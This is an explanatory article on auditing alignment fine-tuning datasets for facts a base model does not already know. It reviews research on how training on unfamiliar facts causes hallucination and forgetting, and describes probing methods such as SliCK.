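# Auditing Alignment Datasets for Mismatch with the Base Model's Own Knowledge

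## Training examples that state more than the model knows

Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant partly by training it on example conversations, and some of the answers in those conversations contain facts the model never learned. Training the model to reproduce these facts may teach it to hallucinate in general, which means fluently stating something false. Auditing an alignment dataset for knowledge mismatch means estimating which answers, or which statements inside them, go beyond what a particular model has already learned, and then deciding what to do about them.

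The first of the two training stages that matter here is pre-training, in which a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, come to encode a great many facts. The facts it can supply from the weights alone, without looking anything up, are its parametric knowledge. This stage produces a base model, which is awkward to talk to. As the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) points out in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, it may respond to a question with an answer or with a list of further questions, since both are natural ways for a text to continue. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar remark on the podcast TalkRL, saying that a raw model has no information ruling out that the user wants a joke or a riddle.

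Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with this. Developers collect demonstrations, each of them a prompt $P$ paired with a target response $R$, the answer they would like to see. They then continue training with the same next-token objective, which comes to minimising

$$-\sum_{(P,R)} \log p_\theta(R \mid P),$$

where $p_\theta(R \mid P)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to the written answer. Nothing in this sum separates the manner of an answer from its content. A demonstration that answers "What is the capital of Mongolia?" with "The capital of Mongolia is Ulaanbaatar" trains the model to reply in one plain sentence without hedging, and it also trains the model to assert Ulaanbaatar. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, call these "two intertwined signals". For a model that learned the capital in pre-training, the second signal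 is nearly redundant. For one that did not, the only way to fit the example is to assert something it has no basis for.

### Gao's and Schulman's arguments

The AI researcher Leo Gao set out the general form of the problem in 2021. Gao's subject was behaviour cloning, which is training a system to copy expert demonstrations by maximum likelihood; SFT is an instance of it. The expert acts on information that the imitator may lack. Write $x$ for what both can see, $h$ for what only the expert has, and $y$ for the response. The imitator cannot condition on $h$, so the best copy it can manage averages over its own guesses:

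$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_h p(y \mid x, h)\, p(h \mid x).$$

Drawing a response from this mixture is equivalent to drawing a guess about $h$ and then responding exactly like an expert who had observed it.

In an invented example, an expert always states the opening year of the Velmar Bridge correctly and without hedging. The model assigns a 40% probability to 1931, 35% to 1932 and 25% to 1933. If it is a perfect imitator, it gives each year at those rates and never expresses doubt, because the expert never did. If the probabilities are well calibrated (each year turns out right as often as its probability implies), the model's answer is right about a third of the time.

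Conversely, an imitator that knows more than its demonstrator will copy the demonstrator's hesitation, asking for information that it then has to ignore to give an equally poor answer. Gao thought this less dangerous, though it makes a model look less capable than it is. The same model can be overconfident in one field and underconfident in another. In theory, including everything the expert knew in the prompt would fix the mismatch, but in practice people leave things out, and the model fills the gaps with unmarked guesses. Gao did not expect more capable models to avoid the problem, since the training objective gives no incentive for calibration.

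Schulman gave the argument its best-known form in a 2023 talk at UC Berkeley, while leading a team working on ChatGPT. As The Decoder reported it, he compared the network's knowledge to a graph of linked facts, and fine-tuning to learning a function that operates on that graph. A model trained to name the genre of Star Wars learns to give correct answers if its graph already contains "sci-fi". But if the model is trained to name the spin-off film about Han Solo and its graph does not contain *Solo*, it learns to answer without having the information, even though the target response is correct in both cases. Schulman added that, conversely, training on wrong answers can teach a network to withhold information.

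Goldberg, expanding on the talk, described two possible results of training a model on an answer it does not know. The model may memorise that one question and answer, which does no harm and little good. Or it may generalise from the example, as fine-tuning is meant to make it do, and learn to make things up. Goldberg concluded that developers need reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a scorer penalises invented ones.

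Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed a more exact account of what the model generalises. For unfamiliar examples, the base model has few useful associations linking the question to its answer. Training can still lower the loss on them by finding the one distribution of answers that does best across the whole set $U$ of unfamiliar demonstrations, whatever the question. With the SFT loss given earlier, that distribution is

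$$q^* = \arg\min_q \Big(-\sum_{(P,R) \in U} \log q(R)\Big).$$

The prompt $P$ does not appear inside the logarithm, so $q^*$ gives each target response the share it has in $U$. The paper calls the result an intelligent "blind guess" and hypothesises that the model falls back on it whenever a later question is also unfamiliar. The guess will contain confident names and dates if all the unfamiliar examples do, and the model will tend to answer "I don't know" if that is how those examples end.

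One reader of Goldberg's post objected that in OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, the supervised version hallucinated less than both the base model and the versions further trained with reinforcement learning. Another replied that the second comparison held only for the largest model. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because it compares fine-tuning with no fine-tuning or with more training, whereas the argument implies a difference between fine-tuning on facts the model knows and on facts it lacks. A better objection was that fine-tuning all the weights might add the missing facts, as pre-training does, though whether it does is an empirical question. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024), which set out to test whether training on new facts causes this harm, cites both Gao and Schulman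 but still describes the harm as a conjecture.

Schulman and Goldberg both started from the observation that the people who write the data usually cannot see what the model knows. A knowledge audit is meant to show them.

### Known is a different matter from true

Auditors need a unit smaller than a whole answer, since a single paragraph can mix familiar and unfamiliar facts. They usually use the atomic claim, a single statement that someone can check on its own. A claim is known if a stated test finds it in the base model's parametric knowledge, and unknown otherwise. Because "known" refers only to the test result, a model can "know" a falsehood, such as an error that was common in its pre-training text.

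Suppose a demonstration about the Velmar Bridge makes four claims:

| Claim in the target response | True? | Base model's answers when asked | Fact check | Knowledge audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It crosses the River Ost | Yes | The Ost, every time | Keep | Keep (known) |
| It opened in 1931 | Yes | 1931, 1932 or 1933 | Keep | Flag (unknown) |
| It is the longest bridge in the country | No | The same mistake, every time | Remove | Keep (known) |
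| Its engineer also built the town's station | No | A different building each time | Remove | Flag (unknown) |

The two procedures disagree about the middle rows. In a real example of the second row, an audit by Becker and colleagues removed the correct statement that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. The base model had answered 27% in all ten trials, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. The third row is a bigger problem for anyone hoping an audit will clean the data, because the falsehood passes the audit, and further training on it is unlikely to help. Ensuring that the data is true still requires comparing claims with outside evidence. A claim that such evidence confirms is a supported claim, whether or not the model knows it.

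### The formal aim

Becker and colleagues write the goal as a condition on sets. Let $\mathcal{C}(R \mid P)$ be the atomic claims in a response that the model must supply for itself, leaving out whatever the prompt already states. Let $\mathcal{K}(M_{\text{base}})$ be the base model's parametric knowledge. The task is to turn the original dataset into a new one, $\mathcal{D}^*$, in which

$$\mathcal{C}(R^* \mid P) \subseteq \mathcal{K}(M_{\text{base}}) \quad \text{for every } (P, R^*) \in \mathcal{D}^*.$$

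Every claim in every target response should fall within the base model's knowledge. The definition of a claim includes know-how that the response leaves unstated. Writing a haiku, for example, requires knowledge of the three-line form and its syllable counts.

The condition does not refer to the real world, which is the same issue as in the third row of the table. Refusals also satisfy it trivially. They make no factual claims, and the empty set is a subset of every set, so a dataset of only refusals would score perfectly. The condition limits what a response may assert but does not require it to use what the model knows, so Gao's underconfident imitator also satisfies it. Whether an audit makes a model more honest (asserting what it has grounds for, and saying so when it does not know) or only less likely to make claims has to be measured.

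The set $\mathcal{K}(M_{\text{base}})$ also cannot be inspected directly, so researchers infer it from the model's behaviour. They use different criteria to turn a matter of degree into a yes or no. Gekhman and colleagues count an answer as known if the model ever produces it in repeated trials, while Becker and colleagues require the model to produce it in response to several differently worded questions.

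### Whose knowledge, and whose answers

Mismatch is defined relative to a particular base model, so it is a property of the dataset and the model together. *Knowledge Verification to Nip Hallucination in the Bud* (Wan, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested four open models on the same set of 70,000 instructions, using multiple-choice questions about the knowledge each instruction required. Pythia 7B lacked that knowledge for about 30% of the dataset. Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B did much better, which the paper attributes to Pythia's much smaller pre-training corpus. Model size also mattered, since Llama-2 13B had fewer mismatches than Llama-2 7B even though both were trained on the same text. Another factor is the age of the pre-training text. For example, the paper describes a request for help with Direct Preference Optimization, a training technique published in 2023, which cannot appear in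 a model's pre-training text if that text is older.

The gap between models can also be small. Becker and colleagues examined 3,467 demonstrations from Open Assistant, a crowd-sourced collection of conversations. Of the claims that needed factual knowledge, they classified 20.6% as unknown to Qwen3 4B and 19.3% as unknown to OLMo 3 7B, though the two models may have lacked different facts. These figures are not directly comparable with Wan's, which count whole instructions and come from a different test.

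Target responses usually come from human annotators or other language models, and both are likely to include more than the model being trained knows. An expert's answer about a rare disease is good because of its specific details, which are what a small model is least likely to know. Stronger models cause the same problem on a larger scale. In 2023 many groups were fine-tuning public base models on ChatGPT's output, and Schulman, according to The Decoder, predicted that this would teach the smaller models to hallucinate more often as well as to follow instructions. Goldberg noted a second problem, that the student may also learn to decline questions that it could have answered but its teacher could not. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that such models picked up ChatGPT's fluent, confident style while their factual accuracy stayed weak. This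 is consistent with Schulman's prediction but doesn't establish the cause, since a weak model may be inaccurate for other reasons. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) concludes that the depth of a training answer should depend on what the model already knows.

### The steps of an audit

Published methods differ a good deal in detail, but most of them follow roughly this order.

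1. Split the response into atomic claims and set aside those that need no factual knowledge, such as opinions or remarks about the prompt. Becker and colleagues got 64,301 claims out of their 3,467 demonstrations, about 18 for each, and set aside 38% of them. Some methods skip this step and judge the demonstration as a whole.

2. Probe the model. A knowledge probe is a test of whether the model has a fact, usually a set of questions about it. Another model can write the questions and grade the replies, but the replies themselves must come from the base model that the developer intends to train. Since base models do not reliably answer questions, testers often put a few worked examples in front of each one.

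3. Set a threshold. Replies vary from one trial to the next, so somebody has to decide how much agreement is enough. The choice matters a great deal: as Becker and colleagues tightened and loosened their rule, the share of claims that counted as known ran from 54% to 85%, with the model and the dataset unchanged.

4. Treat what the audit has flagged. A flagged example is a demonstration that the audit judges to contain unknown claims. The developer can drop it, cut the unknown claims and rewrite the rest, replace the answer with an admission of ignorance, or put the missing facts into the prompt so that the response no longer depends on memory.

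5. Measure the trained model against a copy trained on the untreated data. Counting false statements is not enough. The comparison should also cover coverage, meaning how much correct information the answers contain, and over-refusal, meaning how often the model declines a question it could have answered correctly. Some scores hide both. The version of FActScore that Becker and colleagues use, a measure of the share of claims that evidence supports, treats a refusal as fully supported, so a model that refused every question would get full marks.

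## What learning unknown facts does to a model

Ordinary training data makes it hard to test whether unknown facts do harm, because demonstrations full of unfamiliar facts usually also differ from others in length, topic and difficulty, any of which could make the finished model worse. Gekhman and colleagues instead used training examples that each contained one short fact. Their questions, such as "Who founded Science of Mind?", came from EntityQuestions, a dataset that turns entries in the public database Wikidata into questions with brief answers. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, on sets of 6,142 question-answer pairs, and counted a fact as unknown if the base model never produced it in repeated trials. They varied the share of unknown facts from none of the training set to all of it, while keeping the set's size and mix of question types the same.

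The test questions were about other people and places, so no training example supplied an answer to any of them. This let the researchers define hallucination narrowly, as a wrong answer after fine-tuning to a question that the base model could answer. Whatever the training set, the fine-tuned models correctly answered at most 3.2% of the questions that the base model could not. Differences in test accuracy therefore came almost entirely from questions that the base model could already answer.

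### Harm that arrives late

Accuracy fell as the unknown share rose, at every length of training. But in a dataset of fixed size, more unknown examples also means fewer known ones to learn from, so this drop alone doesn't show that unknown examples do harm. Gekhman and colleagues therefore deleted the unknown examples and trained again on the rest. Deleting them made almost no difference with early stopping, which keeps the version of the model that does best on a separate set of questions. Here that version came after 5 to 10 epochs, or passes through the data. After 50 epochs, by which time the model reproduced every training answer, the models trained with unknown examples were much less accurate than those trained without them, and the gap grew with the unknown share.

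Early stopping works as a crude filter, without anyone having to identify the unknown examples, because the model learns to give the target answer much faster for known examples than for unknown ones. At the early stopping point, it had fitted most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones, so the unknown ones had not yet affected it much.

To put numbers on the harm, the researchers recorded test accuracy after every epoch, for every version of the training set, and fitted a linear regression:

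$$\text{Accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}.$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has fitted so far. These two counts account for 86% of the variation in accuracy ($R^2 = 0.86$). For a dataset that is half known and half unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6% once the model has fitted all the known examples and none of the unknown ones, and 36.4% once it has fitted everything. In the experiment, accuracy on such a dataset fell from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% after 50 epochs. Both measured values are 2.4 points higher than the formula's, but the drop is the same 4.2 points.

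The number of fitted unknown examples rises with training time, so the regression alone could be misleading, because long training might do damage for other reasons. But models trained only on known examples lost very little accuracy between early stopping and the fiftieth epoch, which mostly rules that out. At early stopping, a model trained only on unknown facts still correctly answered 95.6% of the test questions that PaLM 2-S had known best, but by the end of training it answered 55.8% of them.

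The damage also spread to relations that were not in the training data. Gekhman and colleagues had held out seven, such as who founded or wrote something. On these, the regression coefficients were +3.2 for known examples and −3.0 for unknown ones, with an $R^2$ of 0.95. Accuracy fell by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the relations in the training data. So teaching a model the location of an obscure village can make it worse at naming a company's founder. The researchers took this to support the idea that the model learns a habit of answering without grounds. But forgetting could produce the same pattern, and their definition of hallucination deliberately covers both a model that has lost the fact and one that still knows it but answers differently.

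### The same effect in open models

That study used only PaLM 2-S, largely because labelling the data took more than 15 million runs of the model. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on two sizes of Qwen 2.5 and on Llama 3.1 8B. They trained on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested on held-out facts that the base model had always got right.

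In the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, held-out accuracy rose to 93% in the first epoch or two as the model learned the question format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts, and levelled off once it had learned them all. A copy trained only on known facts stayed at about 96%. The two larger models ended at 85–86% with the unknown facts and 95–97% without them, a loss of 11 to 12 points. The effect is therefore not limited to PaLM, though a training set of isolated trivia questions is very different from an alignment dataset.

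Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and responses. Accuracy on 229 held-out known facts rose from 82.1% to 86.9% after three epochs, then fell to 79.5% after five. That final score is 7.4 points below the peak and 2.6 points, or about six questions, below where the model started. They didn't train on a version of Alpaca without its unknown facts, so something other than those facts may have caused the later decline. On this evidence, a developer who trains on such data for two or three epochs would see little forgetting.

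### Bergadena and Milan

Kaplan's team considered three reasons why a model might lose facts in this way. Training may teach it to answer regardless of what it knows, as Schulman suggested. It may lack the capacity to store more facts, so new ones replace old ones. Or new facts may interfere with old facts that the network represents similarly.

In one experiment, a model was taught which country each of up to a million invented places was in. The places had either names spliced together from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, or random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". In both conditions the question was the same, the answers were real countries, and the model learned every invented fact. Training on a million spliced names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training on random identifiers lowered it by 0 to 4 points at every scale from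 a thousand facts to a million. The results were similar when made-up countries or random labels replaced the real countries as answers, with a million facts lowering accuracy by 38 to 41 points for spliced names and 4 points for identifiers.

The team then made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of a spliced name with random characters. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how closely the base model's internal representation of each kind of name resembled its representations of real cities, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They then taught the model 10,000 facts about each kind of name.

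| Invented name | Mean similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Spliced name, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Spliced name, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Spliced name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Their theory of why this happens treats the network as an associative memory, a store that returns an answer when given a key. When the network reads the name of a subject $x$, it forms a vector $k_x$, the key. Every possible answer $y$ has a vector $u_y$ of its own. The store is a matrix $W$, the sum of one product $u_y k_x^\top$ for each fact, and the score of an answer is

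$$s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x.$$

The model gives the answer with the highest score. One training step on a new fact, with subject $x_j$ and answer $a_j$, changes the store by

$$\Delta W_j = \eta\,(u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j)\,k_{x_j}^\top,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}_j$ is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities that the model currently gives them. The step raises the score of the new answer at the expense of the answers the model would otherwise have given. The same matrix serves every other subject, though, so an old subject $x_h$ feels the change too. Its score for answer $y$ moves by

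$$u_y^\top \Delta W_j\, k_{x_h} = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j\rangle \cdot \langle k_{x_j}, k_{x_h}\rangle.$$

The first factor is the strength of the push towards the new answer. The second is the overlap between the two keys, which determines how much the push affects each old fact. Suppose the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece. Bergadena's key is close to Milan's, so Milan's score for Greece also rises, and if enough similar facts raise it further, it overtakes Milan's score for Italy. The push is just as strong when the model learns that Loc_fcfb46ee is in Greece, but that key hardly overlaps with Milan's, so Milan's score for Greece barely changes.

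For $M$ new facts the researchers add up the squared overlaps with the old key, $S_h = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \langle k_{x_j}, k_{x_h}\rangle^2$, and arrive at an approximate rule. The larger the following ratio, the less likely the model is to forget the old fact:

$$\frac{m_h}{\eta}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{S_h}}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions of the vectors and $m_h$ is the margin by which the right answer led its nearest rival before fine-tuning. Forgetting should therefore grow with the number of new facts, their similarity to the old fact and the learning rate, and facts with a small margin should be forgotten first. Another result from the same study fits this last prediction. The two larger models lost 18 to 19 points on facts they had got right under some prompts and wrong under others, compared with 11 to 12 points on facts they had known firmly.

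The rule is poor at predicting the amount of damage. With the similarities from the table put directly into $S_h$, a million random identifiers produce a total about forty times that of 10,000 spliced names, yet they did less than half the damage. One possible reason is that all names share some common component in the network, which inflates every similarity without causing any confusion. Kaplan and colleagues describe the theory as qualitative and use it only to rank the kinds of name. They also derive it under assumptions that their own experiments break, including that no two new facts have the same answer and that the keys stay fixed during training. The model's representations of real places drifted by about 11% during training on spliced names and by about 5% during training on identifiers. The experiments therefore give good evidence that similarity matters, but the mathematics is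 better read as one plausible explanation of how it matters.

The use of invented facts is also a limitation. Gekhman and colleagues had decided against them, partly because a real unknown fact is usually about a subject the model already has some knowledge of. The model may know of a politician without knowing the politician's birthplace, whereas everything about the invented Bergadena is new to it.

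### Where the damage occurs, and when

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small 44-million-parameter model from scratch on made-up biographies of 64,000 people, so they controlled everything it knew. Each biography included details such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. They then fine-tuned the model on biographies of new people. Its knowledge of the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. Mixing old biographies back into the training data helped the model recover later but did not prevent the initial fall.

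This timing conflicts with the PaLM results, in which the early stage of training was nearly harmless even when every example was unknown. The small network may have been more easily damaged because it had been trained only on biographies, and its fine-tuning data covered only new people unless the researchers mixed in old data. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on early stopping in every setting. Gekhman and colleagues also point out that an alignment dataset covers many tasks, and the best time to stop may differ between them.

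The small network also gave some indication of where the damage occurs. Language models like this one alternate attention layers, which move information between words, with feed-forward layers, where researchers often say facts are stored. The network's attention patterns barely changed during fine-tuning. Zucchet and colleagues also built a toy network with a single feed-forward layer and no attention, and it showed the same rapid forgetting. They concluded that new facts were corrupting old ones in the feed-forward layers, which is close to Kaplan's account of interference.

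*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen 2.5 1.5B, fine-tuned on questions about invented people, attended less to the person's name in the question as it learned unknown facts. When the researchers added a penalty that kept the output of the attention layers steady, the model lost fewer facts on the affected type of question and on a general test. This finding differs from the one for the small network, but both may be right. The small network was still training on the same kind of biographies as before, whereas the Qwen model was learning to answer questions, a format in which its attention patterns were perhaps less settled.

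Dang and colleagues also varied how the unknown facts were distributed. Their data covered four types of fact (year of birth, year of death, university and field of study), and in each run they replaced one type entirely with unknown facts and left the other three known. After three epochs, accuracy on birth years fell from 54.9% to 25.2% when birth years were the unknown type, and accuracy on each of the other types fell similarly when that type was unknown. Accuracy on the three types that stayed known barely changed. When they repeated the experiment with real facts from EntityQuestions, accuracy fell by an average of 36.9% on the affected type, 3.3% on the other types in training and 6.9% on a general test set.

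Accuracy suffered most when a type of fact had no known examples left. When the researchers replaced some of a type's known examples with unknown ones and kept the rest, accuracy declined gently until most of the facts were unknown, but when they discarded the remaining known examples, it dropped steeply even with few unknown facts. Some of that drop may come from a lack of practice with that type of question rather than from the unknown facts themselves. Either way, a single percentage for a whole dataset can hide the problem, because a dataset that is 5% unknown could be nearly harmless or could contain one small topic on which the model knows none of the answers.

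The same team found that the harm from training on one task spreads to other tasks more through similar wording than through similar meaning. They trained the model on reasoning questions about people unknown to the model, such as whether someone's birth year is an odd number, and then tested it on variants about known people. Accuracy was 16.6% lower than after training on known people when the variants used similar words but had a different meaning (is the birth year an even number?), and only 6.7% lower when they put the original question in quite different words. Kaplan's spliced names both share letters with real place names and look like places, and either resemblance might be responsible for their effect.

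### Questions the model could never answer

Apart from some of Zucchet's measurements, the results so far concern facts that a model had learned but then failed to give. They cannot show whether the model has become more likely to make things up about subjects it never learned about. If a base model never learned who founded a small company, its fine-tuned version scores zero on that question whether it makes up a name or says it doesn't know.

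Kang and colleagues studied that second kind of behaviour to test their hypothesis that a model falls back on a blind guess learned from its unfamiliar training examples. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The right answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while the right answers to unfamiliar ones were split equally between B and C. On new questions that were easy for it, the fine-tuned model favoured the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, its predictions moved towards half B and half C. A second model, trained identically except that the answers to unfamiliar questions were also spread evenly, moved towards an even spread over all four letters.

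In an experiment on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, a model trained on the correct answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the questions got less familiar. A second model, trained to answer "I don't know" on the unfamiliar examples, increasingly gave that answer as questions got less familiar and still answered the familiar ones. A third model, trained on just as many "I don't know" answers but assigned without regard to familiarity, declined familiar and unfamiliar questions at about the same rate. The "I don't know" answers taught the model about the limits of its knowledge only when they were paired with unfamiliar questions, and a developer needs some sort of knowledge audit to pair them that way.

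The same thing happened under reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues gave the model 2 points for a correct answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, answering is worth

$$2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3$$

points on average. In one run "I don't know" also cost 3 points, so any guess with the slightest chance of success was better. In another it cost nothing, so guessing paid only when $p$ was above 0.6. On unfamiliar questions the first model guessed and the second abstained. Reinforcement learning, which Goldberg recommended as the cure, therefore helps only if the scoring makes ignorance cheaper than error.

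These experiments show that unfamiliar examples shape how a model answers questions beyond its knowledge, but not what happens if a developer removes those examples. The theory makes no prediction for that case, because the model would have no unfamiliar examples from which to learn a blind guess. It might hedge, or it might copy the confident manner of the familiar examples. Results from the small biography network favour the second possibility. It made overconfident predictions about people it had never seen as soon as it began to learn facts about anyone, before any fine-tuning. It was still less confident about strangers than about people it knew, so it had some signal of what it didn't know, but nothing in its training had taught it to use that signal. Kang's team also say that their account covers only wholly unfamiliar questions, and that a better one is needed for the many questions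 a model half knows.

### Guessing, capacity or interference

Limited capacity is the weakest of the three explanations, at least for models of ordinary size. A 1.5-billion-parameter model learned a million facts about random identifiers and forgot almost nothing, which would be surprising if it had already reached its capacity. Capacity may still matter indirectly. In Kaplan's rule, forgetting falls as the number of dimensions $d$ rises, because a larger space leaves more distance between keys. Zucchet and colleagues likewise suggest that storing more people in a network of fixed size would crowd their keys together and make unfamiliar people harder to distinguish from familiar ones. A small model might therefore suffer more interference even before it reaches its capacity.

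Interference is the best-supported explanation for lost facts. It accounts for the difference between identifiers and names, the graded results in between, and the greater fragility of half-known facts. Kaplan and colleagues argue that a purely behavioural account cannot explain the difference between identifiers and names, since the model practised answering unknown questions equally often in both conditions. This is a good objection to the idea that every unknown example makes a model more likely to guess about everything, but a weaker one to Kang's version, in which the model guesses only on questions that seem unfamiliar. A model can easily tell "Loc_fcfb46ee" from "Milan", so it could learn to guess about one without guessing about the other. Kang's theory also predicts no guessing on the held-out facts, because the base model knew them firmly.

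The two explanations mostly address different errors, and both may be true. The same round of fine-tuning could make a model misplace Milan, through overlap with Bergadena, and also teach it to name a country for any unfamiliar village. The fact about Milan may not even be lost, since Kaplan and colleagues allow that it could remain in the weights when the model can no longer recall it.

An auditor would flag different examples under each explanation. If capacity were the problem, every unknown fact would do about the same harm, and the auditor could just count them and set a stricter limit for smaller models.

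If the problem is interference, the facts to flag are unknown ones about subjects that resemble many things the model already knows, such as minor towns, footballers, films and people with common names. A table of serial numbers or product codes could stay in the dataset, even if it was entirely unfamiliar to the model. An auditor could in principle rank examples by the overlap between new and known subjects, since this overlap is visible in the base model before training. A test that only separates known facts from unknown ones cannot produce this ranking, because it treats a realistic name like Bergadena the same as an arbitrary one like Loc_fcfb46ee.

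If the problem is learned guessing, the topic of the unfamiliar examples hardly matters, and the auditor should look at what their answers have in common. Unfamiliar questions answered with an honest "I don't know" are worth keeping. A partial clean-up may help less than it seems to, because the model's blind guess depends on the make-up of the unfamiliar set, not its size. If an audit removes nine out of ten confident answers to unfamiliar questions, the remaining ones still train the model to be confident when it does not know, although the effect may be weaker with fewer examples.

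Under any of these explanations, an audit can also flag too much. The coefficients of +7.3 and −8.3 are nearly equal in size, so wrongly discarding a known example does roughly as much harm as letting the model learn an unknown one. Facts that the model only half knows are the most likely to be wrongly discarded, yet they are useful for training. When Gekhman and colleagues trained only on facts that PaLM 2-S got right under some prompts and not others, test accuracy reached 43.6%, with no significant loss after 50 epochs, compared with 40.5% for facts it always got right. The biography network also improved with further training on people it had rarely seen in training. Its accuracy on them rose from about 50% to nearly 70%, without the collapse caused by training on new people.

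It is harder to decide whether to keep facts the model barely knows. A model trained only on facts that PaLM 2-S never gave as its first choice, but sometimes produced in random sampling, fell from 39.2% to 35.4% accuracy with long training. But leaving such facts out can also lower accuracy. When Kaplan and colleagues trained the smallest Qwen model only on its best-known facts, its accuracy on other barely known facts dropped from around 16% to 4 or 5%, whereas a copy trained on a mixture of known and unknown facts stayed at about 14%. They suspect that training on easy questions teaches the model not to retrieve facts that take more effort to recall.

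## Sampling the model's answers to short questions

The experiments on PaLM 2-S, Qwen and Llama all began by sorting facts into known and unknown, so their results depend on how accurate that sorting was. Gekhman and colleagues used a method called SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). It asks the base model the same short question many times, varying the rest of the prompt, and counts how often the model answers correctly.

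### From 170 answers to one label

To get the base model to answer at all, the researchers put four solved questions of the same type before the target question. For instance, one prompt about Ron Konopka's occupation first gives the occupations of a film director, an actor, a philosopher and a politician, then asks about Konopka and leaves the answer blank. This makes a short job title the most likely continuation (the correct one is "geneticist").

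They drew ten such sets of examples at random for each type of question. Under each of the ten prompts, the model gives one greedy answer, built by always taking the likeliest next token, and 16 sampled answers, in which chance plays a part. A setting called the temperature, $T$, controls how large a part. If the model's ordinary probability for token $i$ is $p_i$, sampling at temperature $T$ picks that token with probability

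$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

SliCK uses $T = 0.5$, which squares every probability and rescales the results, making the most likely tokens even more likely. As $T$ approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy answering. SliCK also samples only from the 40 most likely tokens at each step.

A program then compares all 170 answers with the target. The quantity $P_{\text{Correct}}(q, a; M, T)$ is the estimated chance that model $M$, given randomly chosen examples, answers question $q$ with the correct answer $a$. If $g_i$ is the greedy answer under prompt $i$ and $s_{ij}$ is the $j$-th sampled answer under that prompt, the two estimates are

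$$P_{\text{Correct}}(T=0) \approx \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \mathbf{1}[g_i = a], \qquad P_{\text{Correct}}(T>0) \approx \frac{1}{160}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sum_{j=1}^{16} \mathbf{1}[s_{ij} = a],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the answer matches and 0 otherwise. They determine the category:

| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Real example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Make no difference | Who founded Science of Mind? "Ernest Holmes" every time |
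| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Make no difference | What is the capital of Toledo District? "Belmopan" under one prompt, "Punta Gorda" (correct) under another |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? Greedy answers "film director" and "actor", but "journalist" (correct) in a sample |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | Where is Benedict located? "Louisiana", "Texas" and others, never "Hubbard County" |

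Gekhman and colleagues count the first three categories as known. They reason that a model must have some association with a fact if it sometimes produces the right answer.

Suppose the question is when the invented Velmar Bridge opened, and the target answer is 1931. The greedy answer is 1931 under six prompts and 1932 under four, and 75 of the 160 sampled answers are right. The greedy estimate is 0.6 and the sampled estimate is 0.47, so the fact is MaybeKnown. If no greedy answer were right but three samples were, the estimates would be 0 and 0.019, and the fact would be WeaklyKnown. It would be Unknown only if none of the greedy or sampled answers were 1931. SliCK would therefore keep a claim that a stricter audit, like the one that flagged this date earlier, would treat as unknown.

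A fact can be labelled HighlyKnown even when the model puts most of its probability on wrong answers. The earlier model gave 1931 a probability of 40%, more than any other year. If that held for every choice of examples, the greedy answer would be 1931 ten times out of ten and the fact would be HighlyKnown, with the other 60% of the probability on wrong years.

### How good the labels are

Gekhman and colleagues report that 24% of the facts in EntityQuestions were HighlyKnown to PaLM 2-S, 23% MaybeKnown, 17% WeaklyKnown and 36% Unknown. Their counts for the 81,700 training questions give slightly different shares, with 25% MaybeKnown and 34% Unknown. The Unknown share varied widely by type of question. It was about 5% for questions about which country a place is in, 53% for where someone was born and 54% for where someone studied.

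The researchers could check these labels only indirectly. If a model truly doesn't know a fact and the training data doesn't supply it, the model should still get it wrong after fine-tuning. Consistent with this, the fine-tuned models answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown questions correctly. Accuracy on the other categories also followed the expected order. A model trained on the natural mixture of facts, with early stopping, answered 98.0% of HighlyKnown questions correctly, 67.6% of MaybeKnown, 14.1% of WeaklyKnown and 1.8% of Unknown.

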